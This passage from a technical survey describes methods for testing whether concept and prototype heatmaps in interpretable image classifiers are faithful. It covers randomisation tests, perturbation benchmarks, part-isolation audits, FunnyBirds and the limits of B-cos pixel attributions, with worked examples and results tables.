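None of the three lets the user choose the concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck model with a bias-free linear concept layer on a B-cos backbone would also have exact pixel contributions, and its concepts would have names from the start.

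## Testing whether a concept map is faithful

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort. Adding up a map's pixel scores takes seconds. Covering or altering parts of the image requires running the network more times but still tests the network in use. Comparing a map with ground truth requires annotated photographs or a network trained on artificial images.

### Exact sums and randomised weights

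If a method is meant to satisfy completeness, the user can test it by adding up the pixel scores and comparing the total with the concept activation, or with its difference from a baseline. For an activation of 4.392, a total of 4.391 probably reflects rounding. A total of 3.9 means that 11% of the activation comes from something other than pixels, such as a bias, a stored mean in a normalisation layer or a transformer's position vectors. The gap can vary between images, so testing one image isn't enough.

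Checking that the scores add up exactly can't detect scores in the wrong place. Tomczyk and colleagues note that any linear final layer gives an exact sum, however much information each feature contains from the rest of the image.

The model-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks whether a map depends on what the network learned. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, computes the map again and compares the two. If the map for a bird photo barely changes, it may only be tracing edges or the bird's outline. For a concept map, the tester can first randomise the concept's own vector or prototype, then the layers, beginning with the last. If randomising the vector or prototype doesn't change the map, the map would look the same for "red wing" and "yellow beak".

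Tomczyk and colleagues applied the test to IsoPartFormer, their transformer that encodes each part separately. They randomised the species prototypes, then the fine-tuned blocks at the end of the network as well. The rank correlation between the old and new contributions fell to zero on birds and aircraft. The earlier blocks kept their pretrained weights, so this result doesn't show whether the explanation depends on them.

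Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful. ProtoPNet's upsampled maps should pass, because randomizing the weights changes the grid of similarities. Even the network that swaps rows and columns should pass, although its heatmap is flipped along the diagonal.

### Changing pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues designed their spatial misalignment benchmark to detect maps that leave out relevant pixels. For each test photograph, it works as follows:

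1. Find the prototype with the highest activation and draw the usual box around the top 10% of its upsampled map.
2. Calculate how each pixel affects the activation, and change the pixels outside the box slightly in the direction that lowers it.
3. Repeat this for 40 steps, changing a pixel by at most 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total.
4. Compute the activation and draw the box again.

Three measures compare the original image x with the altered image x̄:

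location change = 1 − (area shared by the two boxes / area covered by either box)

activation change = (g(x) − g(x̄)) / g(x)

rank change = r(x̄) − r(x)

Here g is the prototype's activation, and r is the number of prototypes of other species with a higher activation. The benchmark averages each measure over all test photographs and records the loss of accuracy.

Suppose a box 100 pixels square moves 20 pixels sideways. The old and new boxes share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, so the location change is 33%. If the activation falls from 4 to 3, the activation change is 25%. If 12 prototypes of other species now have a higher activation and none did before, the rank change is 12.

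The table gives the results for standard training on CUB with a ResNet-34, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

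ProtoPNet's activation fell by almost a quarter although nothing inside the box had changed. Its box's location changed by 24%, which would correspond to a sideways shift of about 14% of the box's width if the box kept its size. ProtoPool's box moved furthest even though its activation fell by only 11.2%, so a small drop in activation doesn't mean that the box stays in place.

TesNet did best on most measures. It projects feature vectors onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances to them. Removing its two special training losses made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suggest that the similarity function explains its robustness. The difference in similarity functions also makes activation changes hard to compare between networks, because ProtoPNet's similarity falls steeply near a perfect match. Rank changes depend less on the scale of the similarity.

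The backbone also matters. With a VGG16, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to the smaller receptive field.

### Training the network to ignore the outside

Sacha and colleagues also tried to reduce the misalignment through training. Their alignment loss requires two passes through the network for each image. After the first pass, the method picks a random prototype of the correct species, keeps the top 10% of pixels in its upsampled map and sets all others to zero. The second pass uses this masked image. The loss is the distance between the prototype's similarity grids from the two passes:

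alignment loss = ‖s − s̄‖

It falls to zero if hiding everything outside the marked region leaves the grid unchanged. The extra pass lengthens training by about 40%.

The other remedy, masking augmentation, adds almost no time. Half of the training images each receive one to six rectangles, with sides between 10% and 50% of the image's width or height. Each rectangle is grey, contains random noise or adds noise to the pixels beneath it.

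| ProtoPNet training | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy after | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 68.2% | 8.2 |
| Alignment loss, weight 10 | 18.3% | 2.9% | 4.8 | 66.5% | 6.8 |
| Masking only | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.8 | 77.0% | 1.6 |
| Both | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 74.0% | 2.5 |

Masking alone gave much of the improvement and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. TesNet did best overall with masking and no alignment loss. Masking is therefore worth trying first, with the alignment loss as an option if the box still moves too much. ProtoPool barely improved with either method, and its location change fell only from 31.8% to 30.0%.

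The remedies train the network on changes much like those in the benchmark. A better score may partly mean that the network tolerates disturbed pixels, even if it still relies on evidence from outside the box. A different test, such as covering the wing, would help show whether it still relies on that evidence.

### Whether gradient steps are too artificial

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, argue that unrealistic changes, such as masking out pixels, can make a network behave unexpectedly because its training images contained nothing similar. This objection applies even more strongly to the gradient steps, which are designed to disturb a particular network as much as possible. Natural photographs are very unlikely to contain the resulting patterns, so the benchmark shows that outside pixels can affect a prototype, but not how much they usually do.

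The limit of 0.4 can also allow a large change, depending on how pixel values are scaled. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is plainly visible. If colours are divided by their usual standard deviation before they reach the network, it is about 9% of the brightness range.

Sacha and colleagues define misalignment as the largest change in similarity that any alteration outside the marked region can cause, so a worst-case search still makes sense. It suits someone who needs assurance that the rest of the image cannot affect the similarity. But a low score doesn't prove this, since a 40-step search may miss a pattern that changes the similarity more. Only a limit on the receptive field can guarantee that the rest of the image has no effect.

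*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses a milder version of the test, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside the box. It applies the test to maps from prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) and measures separately how far the best grid position and the highlighted region move. This helps to distinguish a change in the network from a change in the display.

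Mild noise has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the image content recognisable. If a "red wing" prototype actually responds to the head, the activation may hardly change because the head is still visible through the noise, and a wrong map could pass the test. Testing whether the prototype depends on the head requires removing the head.

### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues remove image content in two ways. Their isolation audit applies to any classifier that attributes its decision to image regions, although they tested it only on vision transformers.

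One test is to encode each region separately, as in IsoPartFormer. If accuracy collapses, either the classifier depended on information from outside the regions in its explanation, or it can't handle such unusual inputs. Retraining the last blocks and the classification layer on isolated regions helps distinguish between these causes.

The other half of the audit changes the photograph. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that the classifier credits to region n in image x. The image xₙ shows only region n, and x₋ₙ shows everything except region n. The audit replaces the removed pixels with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise, and calculates two measures:

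cross-part conflation = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

Cross-part conflation measures how much the evidence for a region changes when the rest of the image is removed, and retained evidence measures how much of that evidence remains when the region itself is removed. Ideally, both would be zero.

Suppose a classifier credits the following evidence to a bird's head and wing:

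| Image | Head | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 4 | 2 |
| Only that part visible | 3 | 1 |
| That part covered | 3 | 1.5 |

Hiding the rest of the bird changes each part's evidence by 1, so the cross-part conflation is 2/6, or 33%. Covering the parts leaves 4.5 of the original 6, so the retained evidence is 75%. The two percentages needn't add up to 100%. Here the head alone gives 3, and the rest of the bird without the head also gives 3, so either one provides most of the evidence.

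The audit can also find interactions between inputs even when the contributions sum exactly to the output. For the input (3, 4), the earlier B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 had contributions of 1.8 and 3.2, which sum to its output of 5. If the second input becomes zero, the first input's contribution falls to 1.08, although the first input hasn't changed. If the first becomes zero instead, the second's contribution falls to 2.56. The cross-part conflation is the sum of these two drops divided by the output, (0.72 + 0.64) / 5, or 27%. The retained evidence is zero, because an input of zero contributes nothing. It would usually be higher in a B-cos image classifier, because a grey patch still has non-zero colour channels. Tomczyk and colleagues compared the B-cos transformer only on accuracy, because its explanations aren't divided into parts.

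### Results for existing networks

The table gives the results on CUB. The columns on conflation and retained evidence use 200 test photographs, with the average colour as the filling. ProtoPNet has a small transformer backbone here instead of its original convolutional one. The model by Zhu and colleagues builds its part prototypes from the features of a large pretrained network. SOP ("sum of parts") encodes groups of patches separately.

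| Network | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | After retraining | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
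| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

Across the three fillings, the five networks other than SOP kept 62% to 108% of a part's evidence after the part was covered. A figure above 100% means that covering the parts increased their total evidence. If a bird's wing were covered, for example, these networks would still credit most of the original score to "wing". For these networks, a map of a part's location is therefore a poor guide to where the part's evidence came from.

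ProtoViT's results look contradictory because its conflation was only 9.8% but its retained evidence was 82.5%. The part and the rest of the bird might each supply enough evidence, as in the worked example, or the scores might hardly respond to the image at all. A score that was always 4, for instance, would have a conflation of zero and a retained evidence of 100%. Measuring the same scores on a blank image would help decide between these explanations, and so would subtracting the blank image's scores before calculating the percentages.

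The size of the regions also affects isolated accuracy. ProtoViT scored 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the larger parts from their own model, its isolated accuracy rose to 44.8%. They cite this as evidence that the isolation procedure works. The increase also suggests that much of the drop in accuracy came from the small size of ProtoViT's regions.

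### Whether isolation is a fair test

The networks in the audit had been trained on whole photographs, so an image showing only a head was unlike their training images. Part of each drop in accuracy could come from this difference rather than from the networks' reliance on the hidden parts.

Retraining partly addresses the objection. PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1%, 3.7 points below its original accuracy, so its parts contain nearly enough information to identify the species. Most of its 33-point drop therefore doesn't reflect a limit of the design. But retraining changes the network, so it can't show that the original used only those parts. The 66% of evidence that remained after a part was covered suggests that the original also used information from outside them.

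ProtoPNet and ProtoViT recovered only to 54.3% and 15.4%. Their regions may contain too little information to do much better. However, retraining changed only the last blocks and the classification layer. Training the whole network on isolated regions might recover more.

The training procedure also affects the comparisons on other datasets. On aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% originally, 29.5% with isolated regions and 84.7% after retraining. The retrained network far outperformed the original despite having less context, so the original training was probably a poor fit for that dataset. For each retrained model, Tomczyk and colleagues used the better of two training procedures, their own and the competitor's.

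Retained evidence is the fairest of the audit's measures because it removes only one region at a time, so the photograph still resembles a normal one, such as a bird partly hidden by a branch. Filling the removed region in several ways also helps. Blurring preserves much of a part's colour, which could explain why even IsoPartFormer retained 18.8% with blur but 5.9% with the average colour.

The team that built IsoPartFormer, a rival model, also ran the audit, and the audit's definition of a faithful explanation matches how that model works. IsoPartFormer has zero conflation by construction, so its score adds no independent evidence. Some results suggest that the test isn't simply arranged to favour it. SOP, a competitor, also did well on both pixel measures, and a version of IsoPartFormer with full attention retained 86.0% of its evidence. The earlier finding by Sacha and colleagues that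 pixels outside the box affect prototypes also supports this view. Researchers without a competing model should still repeat the audit.

### Artificial birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds avoids much of the problem of unfamiliar inputs by including birds with missing parts in the training images. Removing a tail during a test therefore produces a kind of image the network was trained on. Hesse and colleagues generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 artificial species. A complete bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail attached to a neutral body, and each species has a unique combination of part designs. If an image lacks a part, every species that matches the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

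The part-removal scores for ConEx and SIC come from this dataset. They rescale the rank correlation between each part's importance in the explanation and the effect of removing it:

score = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation

With only five parts, the correlation for a single image is coarse. Swapping two neighbouring parts in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.9. Removing parts one at a time also misses interactions. If either the beak or the eyes alone are enough to identify the species, both appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation because most explanations also assign a separate score to each part.

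Other tests check whether the model still predicts the same species when only the highlighted parts remain, and whether its prediction changes when those parts are removed. An explanation that highlighted the whole bird would do well on both. Hesse and colleagues therefore lower an explanation's score if it highlights parts or background objects whose removal reduces the logit by less than 5%.

In a test of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, BagNet had the best overall result. B-cos maps did better than the other methods on the same backbone. All methods were weak at ranking parts by importance, even when they found the important areas.

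ProtoPNet's boxes performed poorly. In 1,000 matches between a test image and a prototype, only 510 of the test-image boxes touched a part that also appeared in the prototype's own box. Of the test-image boxes, 26.3% touched no part and 18.5% contained four or five parts. These figures describe the displayed boxes, so we can't tell from them whether the prototypes or the upsampled maps were at fault. Repeating the count with PRP maps would help separate the two.

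To test a concept map on FunnyBirds, the experimenter should record the concept activation instead of the species' logit. Removing the tail should reduce the activation of "striped tail" more than removing the beak does. The test could also reveal the problem seen on CUB, where the bird's head predicts concepts for other parts. FunnyBirds has only 50 species but 288 possible combinations of the four parts other than the tail, so those parts usually identify the species and therefore its tail.

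FunnyBirds requires a network trained on artificial birds, so a good result supports the explanation method and architecture but doesn't validate the maps of a network already in use on real photographs.

### Consistency and stability against annotated parts

On real photographs, part annotations can show whether a prototype consistently highlights the same body part. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) defines two scores for this. Both are based on a list of the annotated parts inside a fixed-size box around the highest point of the upsampled map.

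The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test images of the prototype's species. Carmichael and colleagues also used this score for PixPNet.

The stability score measures how often the list of parts in the box stays exactly the same after the image is altered with random noise or with gradient-based changes that disturb the prototype's map. A prototype whose box always lies in the sky has an empty list before and after the change, so it counts as perfectly stable. That prototype would fail the consistency test, which is a good reason to report both scores.

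Carmichael and colleagues criticise the fixed 72 × 72 pixel box and the 80% threshold as arbitrary, and recommend averaging the frequencies without a threshold. With the threshold, a prototype that covers the beak in 79% of images counts as inconsistent, while one that covers it in 80% counts as fully consistent. Schlinge and colleagues also drop the threshold, but they average over the parts as well, so their consistency scores aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues.

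The box covers about a tenth of a 224-pixel image and can contain several parts. The beak, forehead, crown, eyes and throat lie close together, so a prototype near the head can reach the threshold through any of them. As with the C²-score, a map that always highlights the same wrong part can still score well.

Huang and colleagues found that consistency and stability scores were strongly correlated with accuracy across part-prototype networks, but accuracy is not a substitute for either score. *OPAL* (2026) presents a prototype network that scored 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability on CUB. Removing two of its mechanisms barely affected accuracy but markedly lowered both scores.

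The scores also don't measure where the evidence came from. In the comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues, the model by Zhu and colleagues scored 63.0 for consistency, second only to IsoPartFormer, which means its prototypes usually landed on the same part. But it kept 85.6% of a part's evidence after the part was covered, so most of that evidence didn't depend on the part being visible.

### A short protocol

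For a concept map on a network already in use, the following order finds the most obvious faults first:

1. Add up the pixel scores on a few hundred images, if the method promises completeness, and report any remainder.
2. Randomise the concept's vector and then the network's layers. Reject the map if it hardly changes.
3. Cover the highlighted region, then an equally large region elsewhere, and record the concept activation each time. Repeat this with at least two fillings.
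4. Keep only the highlighted region and record the activation again. Include a blank image for comparison.
5. Use gradient steps outside the region if the map has to support a claim that the rest of the image cannot matter.
6. Compare the map with annotated parts to find out whether the concept responds to the part in its name.

A map that passes the removal tests but does badly in the last step may be correctly showing that the network uses the wrong part of the image.

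### When the tests disagree

Keeping only the highlighted region may preserve the activation, while covering that region barely lowers it. The image then probably contains the evidence twice, as in a photograph with two matching wings. A large drop in activation when both wings are covered would confirm this. If the activation also stays high on the blank image, it hardly depends on the picture, so no map of it is very informative.

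A map may also pass the covering test but fail under gradient steps. In that case, the network normally relies on the highlighted region, but unusual patterns elsewhere can disturb it. This weakness may be acceptable for studying bird photographs, but not for a system that someone might try to deceive.

SOP's results conflict in a different way. It had little conflation or retained evidence, but the rank correlation between its reported contributions and the effects of removing regions was only 0.04. SOP groups patches separately for each image, so covering one region may also change the other groups. Its evidence can therefore come from the right pixels without predicting the effect of removing some of them.

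In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered regions of retinal images, measured how the concept scores changed and fitted a simpler model to predict those changes. They found that the best system depended on the criterion. Concepts from MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, were better localised, and the simpler model predicted their changes well (R² = 0.85). Concepts from a vision-language model were more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some image artefacts. Averaging these results would hide differences that matter to users. Someone outlining lesions needs good localisation, while someone checking whether a "blood vessel" score depends on the vessels should give more weight to faithfulness.

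## How precise a concept map can be

A B-cos network can divide a concept activation among the pixels so that their shares add up exactly to the activation. However, the same activation can be divided exactly in other ways, and none of these divisions is guaranteed to match the effect of removing pixels. The map can also show finer detail than the evidence supports.

### Different sums with the same total

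Suppose a concept activation is the product of two inputs, f = x₁x₂, with values 2 and 3. The activation is 6, and we can write it as weights times inputs in several ways:

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Contributions at (2, 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| 0 and x₁ | 0 and 6 | 6 |
| x₂/2 and x₁/2 | 3 and 3 | 6 |

Each row is dynamic-linear and gives the right total for every input. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both produce the even division.

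A network's structure determines which of these divisions its trace gives. A layer might use x₁ to set how strongly it passes on x₂, as attention does, and a B-cos trace would then give all the credit to x₂. Another network could compute the same function with the roles swapped, and its trace would give all the credit to x₁. The trace therefore describes how a particular network computes the activation, and networks with identical outputs can have different maps.

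Even a linear unit has this ambiguity, because the result depends on how the network encodes colour. Take a unit that computes x₁ − x₂, where white is 1 and black is 0. If the first pixel is white and the second black, the output is 1, and the white pixel contributes all of it. B-cos networks also receive 1 − x for each colour value, so the unit can compute the same function as:

½x₁ − ½(1 − x₁) − ½x₂ + ½(1 − x₂)

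Each pixel now contributes one half, including the black pixel, which previously contributed nothing. The output for every image is unchanged. For a concept such as "striped wing", the encoding can therefore determine whether the map highlights only the light stripes or both the light and the dark ones.

### Contributions and removal effects

The earlier B-cos unit, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, divides its output of 5 for the input (3, 4) into contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to zero lowers the output by 3.92, to 1.08, although that input contributed only 3.2. The other 0.72 comes from the first input, whose contribution drops from 1.8 to 1.08 even though its value is still 3.

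The cause is that the effective weights depend on the whole input. With both inputs present, the cosine is 1 and the first weight is 0.6. Without the second input, the cosine is 0.6 and the first weight falls to 0.36. For any set of pixels S, the effect of setting them to zero has two parts:

f(x) − f(x without S) = Σ wᵢ(x)xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ(x) − wᵢ(x without S)) xᵢ

The left-hand sum is the contribution of the pixels in S, and it is all that a contribution map shows. The right-hand sum runs over all the other pixels and measures how their weights change. Removing the first input instead lowers the output by 2.44, so the two removal effects add up to 6.36, more than the whole output.

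In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) worked out when this gap disappears for the step from concepts to a class. They compared three scores for a concept: the effect of removing it, the effect of adding it alone to an empty representation, and its value times the gradient. If the class score is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, all three scores agree, and their total across concepts is exactly the class score minus that constant. When the class score is instead a product x₁x₂ equal to 6, removal and the gradient each give both inputs a score of 6, while adding either input alone gives 0. The totals are therefore 12, which is 6 too high, and 0, which is 6 too low. For other functions, they bound the error using the function's curvature and the size of the concept values.

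In a concept bottleneck model with a linear classifier, a user can work out the effect of removing a concept from that concept's contribution to the logit. This doesn't hold for the step from pixels to a concept in a deep network, so a claim such as "without the wing, this activation would fall by 3" needs a masking experiment, even if the wing's pixels contribute exactly 3.

### What alignment adds

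Defenders of B-cos maps accept that other exact decompositions exist, such as the hard-to-read linear summary of a ReLU network. Böhle and colleagues argue that W(x) is the natural one because the network effectively applies this matrix to the image, and training aligns its rows with the patterns the network detects, so that it also resembles the object.

The argument works well for a single unit. The cosine factor multiplies all the inputs alike, so their shares are the same as in the plain weighted sum. When the weights and the input point in exactly the same direction, the gradient also equals the effective weights. Contributions then predict the effect of small changes, but are less accurate for larger ones. In the example, lowering the second input by a tenth, from 4 to 3.6, reduces the output by 0.326, close to a tenth of that input's contribution of 3.2.

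Real units are rarely aligned that well, and the effective weights and the gradient quickly diverge as alignment weakens. For the earlier input (4, 3), they divide the output quite differently even though the cosine is 0.96. Good alignment makes W(x) a reasonable convention for dividing an activation, but it doesn't determine how to share credit between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. Nor does W(x) reliably predict what happens when a whole wing is removed.

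### Grid positions, patches and pixels

A map made by enlarging a grid can't locate anything more finely than the grid's spacing. The table gives the spacing for some common networks.

| Network | Image width | Grid | Pixels per grid position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| Transformer, 16-pixel patches | 224 | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| Transformer, 14-pixel patches | 224 | 16 × 16 | 196 |
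| Transformer, 14-pixel patches | 448 | 32 × 32 | 196 |

Doubling the image width from 224 to 448 pixels leaves the patch size in pixels unchanged, so each patch covers a quarter as much of the bird. Interpolating the 32 × 32 grid back to image size produces 200,704 pixel values from 1,024 numbers, so the smooth outline around a beak in such an overlay comes from the interpolation. The error is at least the patch spacing and can be larger, because every patch vector in a transformer can contain information from the whole photograph.

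A B-cos trace scores each pixel separately, so the map does not have to be enlarged from a coarser grid. Its fine detail can still come from the network's architecture rather than the bird. Böhle and colleagues found a grid pattern in the maps of B-cos ResNets, which they attribute to the way these networks reduce resolution. A layer that skips every other position gives some pixels fewer routes to the output than their neighbours. The pattern faithfully shows that those pixels contribute less, but it does not show details of the bird, such as its feathers.

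Vision transformers produced sparser maps, and adding a convolutional stem made them more coherent. Böhle and colleagues moved one photograph diagonally by up to four pixels in each direction. The maps were generally consistent, and more stable with the stem than without it. A user can repeat this test on a concept map by shifting the photograph, recomputing the map and shifting the map back. Detail that changes between shifts shouldn't support a claim about the bird. Averaging the realigned maps removes much of this detail, and the averaged scores add up to the average activation, apart from the scores of any pixels lost at the border.

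### Contributions that cancel

Pixel scores can be negative, and this affects even a simple question such as how much of an activation came from the wing. Suppose a concept activation of 4 has these contributions:

| Region | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Rest of the image | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Whole image | 9 | −5 | 4 |

The wing supplies half of the net activation but two thirds of the positive contributions. The coloured B-cos images show only pixels with a positive total, which makes the wing's share look like two thirds. An explanation should give both the positive and the negative totals for a region, especially when these totals are large compared with the activation.

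Neighbouring pixels can also cancel each other out. If one contributes 0.50 and the next −0.48, a full-resolution map shows two strong pixels, while a map smoothed by averaging the two shows both at 0.01. Böhle and colleagues smoothed their maps before the grid pointing game to account better for such negative scores.

They also found that localisation improved when they kept only the strongest 11,300 or so pixels, about 2.5% of a 3 × 3 grid of photographs. The weak contributions they discarded were more often on the wrong photograph. Böhle and colleagues note that such contributions may still be faithful to the model. Trimming a map makes it look more precise, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the activation. Adding up the scores within each region keeps the total exact but loses detail.

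### Concepts without a compact location

Some concepts occupy large regions of an image. "Wooden texture" can cover a whole table, and "forest" can cover everything behind a bird. A correct map of such a concept must be spread out too.

Heatmaps are usually drawn with a colour scale stretched from the lowest score to the highest, which can hide how widely a concept's contributions are spread. If an activation of 4.392 were spread almost evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel image, each pixel would contribute about 0.00009, and the stretched scale would turn small variations around that value into hot spots. Using the same scale for all concepts in an image avoids this problem, as does stating how many pixels it takes to reach 80% of the positive contributions, the measure that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used for the size of FaCT's concepts.

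Other concepts depend on relations between pixels. A photograph is dim because of its overall brightness, so the dimness has no specific location in the image. Covering any tenth of the image would barely change the activation. A wing is striped because light and dark areas alternate, so neither the light pixels nor the dark ones are the stripes by themselves. A pixel map can still divide such an activation exactly among the pixels, but each score is only a pixel's share of the total, and a person looking for the concept's position will misread the scores.

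Human annotations can also be the wrong standard for precision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show a FaCT concept for ship masts, which their annotated dataset doesn't label as a part, and one for the blaze on a dog's face, which is smaller than the labelled part. Both concepts have a clear location, so a low overlap with the annotations would come from the choice of labels rather than an imprecise map.

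### When one part stands for the whole

A beak may be only a few pixels wide and, without the head around it, could be mistaken for a twig. To recognise it, a network must also use the surrounding pixels, so the vector at the beak's position contains information about more than the beak. In the same way, the vector can include the colour of the legs, which the network may then use to predict the colour of the beak.

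Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how far this goes inside a single object. Metonymy is the figure of speech in which a part or attribute stands for the whole, as in "the crown" for a monarchy. They divided birds and faces into parts and described each part in two ways:

- **Late masking** runs the whole image through a pretrained transformer, then averages the patch vectors that lie within the part.
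- **Early masking** blocks attention between parts in every layer, so a part's description depends only on its own patches.

For each part, they trained a linear classifier on that part's vectors to predict the attributes of all parts. They measured prediction quality by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. The part specificity for a group of attributes, such as those of the head, is the average precision from the matching part's vectors minus the average precision from the other parts' vectors. If head vectors predicted head attributes with an average precision of 0.60 and the vectors of other parts predicted them with 0.57, the part specificity for the head would be 0.03.

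The table shows results for five pretrained transformers. The DINO models and MAE learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned from images with captions.

| Transformer | Birds (CUB), late | Birds (CUB), early | Faces (CelebA), late | Faces (CelebA), early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
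| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one. On faces, specificity was 4 to 15 times higher with early masking, which is strong evidence that the vectors mix information from different parts. Models designed to keep information local did not solve the problem. The best of them on faces, the segmentation model SAM, scored 0.094 with late masking.

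The results on birds are less clear. Aniraj and colleagues describe the improvement as around threefold, but across these five models it ranges from 1.2-fold to 3.7-fold. Even with early masking, the specificity never exceeded 0.07. When the network encodes a wing without access to the head, that encoding still predicts the head's attributes nearly as well as the head's own encoding does, because the colours of a bird's parts tend to be correlated. Aniraj and colleagues think this correlation probably explains the difference between the datasets, so they compare late masking with early masking instead of with an ideal score. The correlation also makes CUB a poor dataset for distinguishing leakage from real regularities in birds.

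The experiment also measures the information a linear classifier can extract from a part's vector, which may be more than a given concept model uses. Covering tests by Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that several part-based networks do use this information.

The result means that a concept map can mark a patch without marking the pixels that its evidence came from. An attention map can outline the wing perfectly while the wing's vector contains the colour of the head. A pixel trace through a B-cos transformer would trace the values that attention carried from the head to the wing back to the head's pixels, but it would not include the head's influence on the attention weights.

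### Isolation and the size of the parts

Aniraj and colleagues also trained a two-stage network. The first stage finds the parts and the second encodes each one separately, which takes about twice as much computation. They tested it on chest X-rays by checking how often the part with the highest score for a finding overlapped the area that radiologists had outlined. The two overlapped in 58% of cases with an ordinary single-stage network and 76% with the best two-stage version.

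The paper attributes the gain to strict isolation, but another version isolated the parts just as strictly and reached only 56%. Unlike that version, the better one is trained using hard part boundaries for its predictions but soft boundaries for calculating how to adjust the parts, so it can learn that a larger part would help. Its parts also grew the most. The test counts even a single pixel of overlap, so larger parts pass it more easily, and some of the improvement may come from their size alone.

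Once a part's vector could no longer include information from outside the part, the part grew until it contained enough evidence to predict the attributes. The single-stage network's compact parts had looked more precise because some of the evidence came from outside them. For many concepts, there may be no small region that contains all the evidence.

### An objection to B-cos explanations

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object to B-cos explanations on other grounds. They use "alignment" for a link between an explanation and a prediction, not between weights and inputs. In their sense, an explanation is aligned if its scores are part of the model, the model builds its prediction directly from those scores through a simple operation, and the scores apply to features that people can interpret.

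B-cos networks fail the directness condition, which Lobet and Chiaromonte call immediate precedence. Lobet and Chiaromonte accept that such a network can be written as weights times pixels, W(x)x. But this form appears only after someone collapses all the network's layers into one matrix. The network itself multiplies the pixels by weights in its first layer, passes the result through many more layers, and never uses the collapsed matrix to compute its output.

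Their alternative, the PiNet, performs the multiplication at the end. An encoder and a decoder turn the image x into one coefficient πᵢ(x) for each feature zᵢ, which can be a pixel. The network then takes what Lobet and Chiaromonte call a second look at the features:

output = a + Σ πᵢ(x) × zᵢ

The coefficients exist before the prediction, and changing one changes the output by a known amount, whereas nobody can edit W(x) directly in a B-cos network. This difference doesn't make the scores more accurate as a division of the output, since both sums are exact. It also doesn't bring the scores closer to the effects of removing pixels. The encoder takes the whole image as input, so deleting a pixel can change every coefficient, just as it changes every weight in W(x).

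Training determines which exact sum the PiNet learns. For f = x₁x₂, it could learn any of the three divisions in the first table. A variant that sets every zᵢ to 1 constrains the map even less, because any map with the right total gives the right output.

Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in artificial images. A version with a very simple decoder classified the images accurately and satisfied their definition of alignment, but its maps located the triangles barely better than chance. Decoders that preserve spatial structure solved this problem. After the researchers tuned the display threshold, the improved PiNets performed about as well as Grad-CAM. The comparison included no B-cos network, so the experiments don't show that immediate precedence produces better maps than W(x).

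Giving a PiNet just 25 correct maps along with 800 class labels substantially improved its maps. For a concept model, outlining the concept in a few dozen photographs may therefore improve localisation more than changing the attribution method. The test images contained only simple shapes, so photographs of birds might need more outlines.

### Sufficient conditions instead of heatmaps

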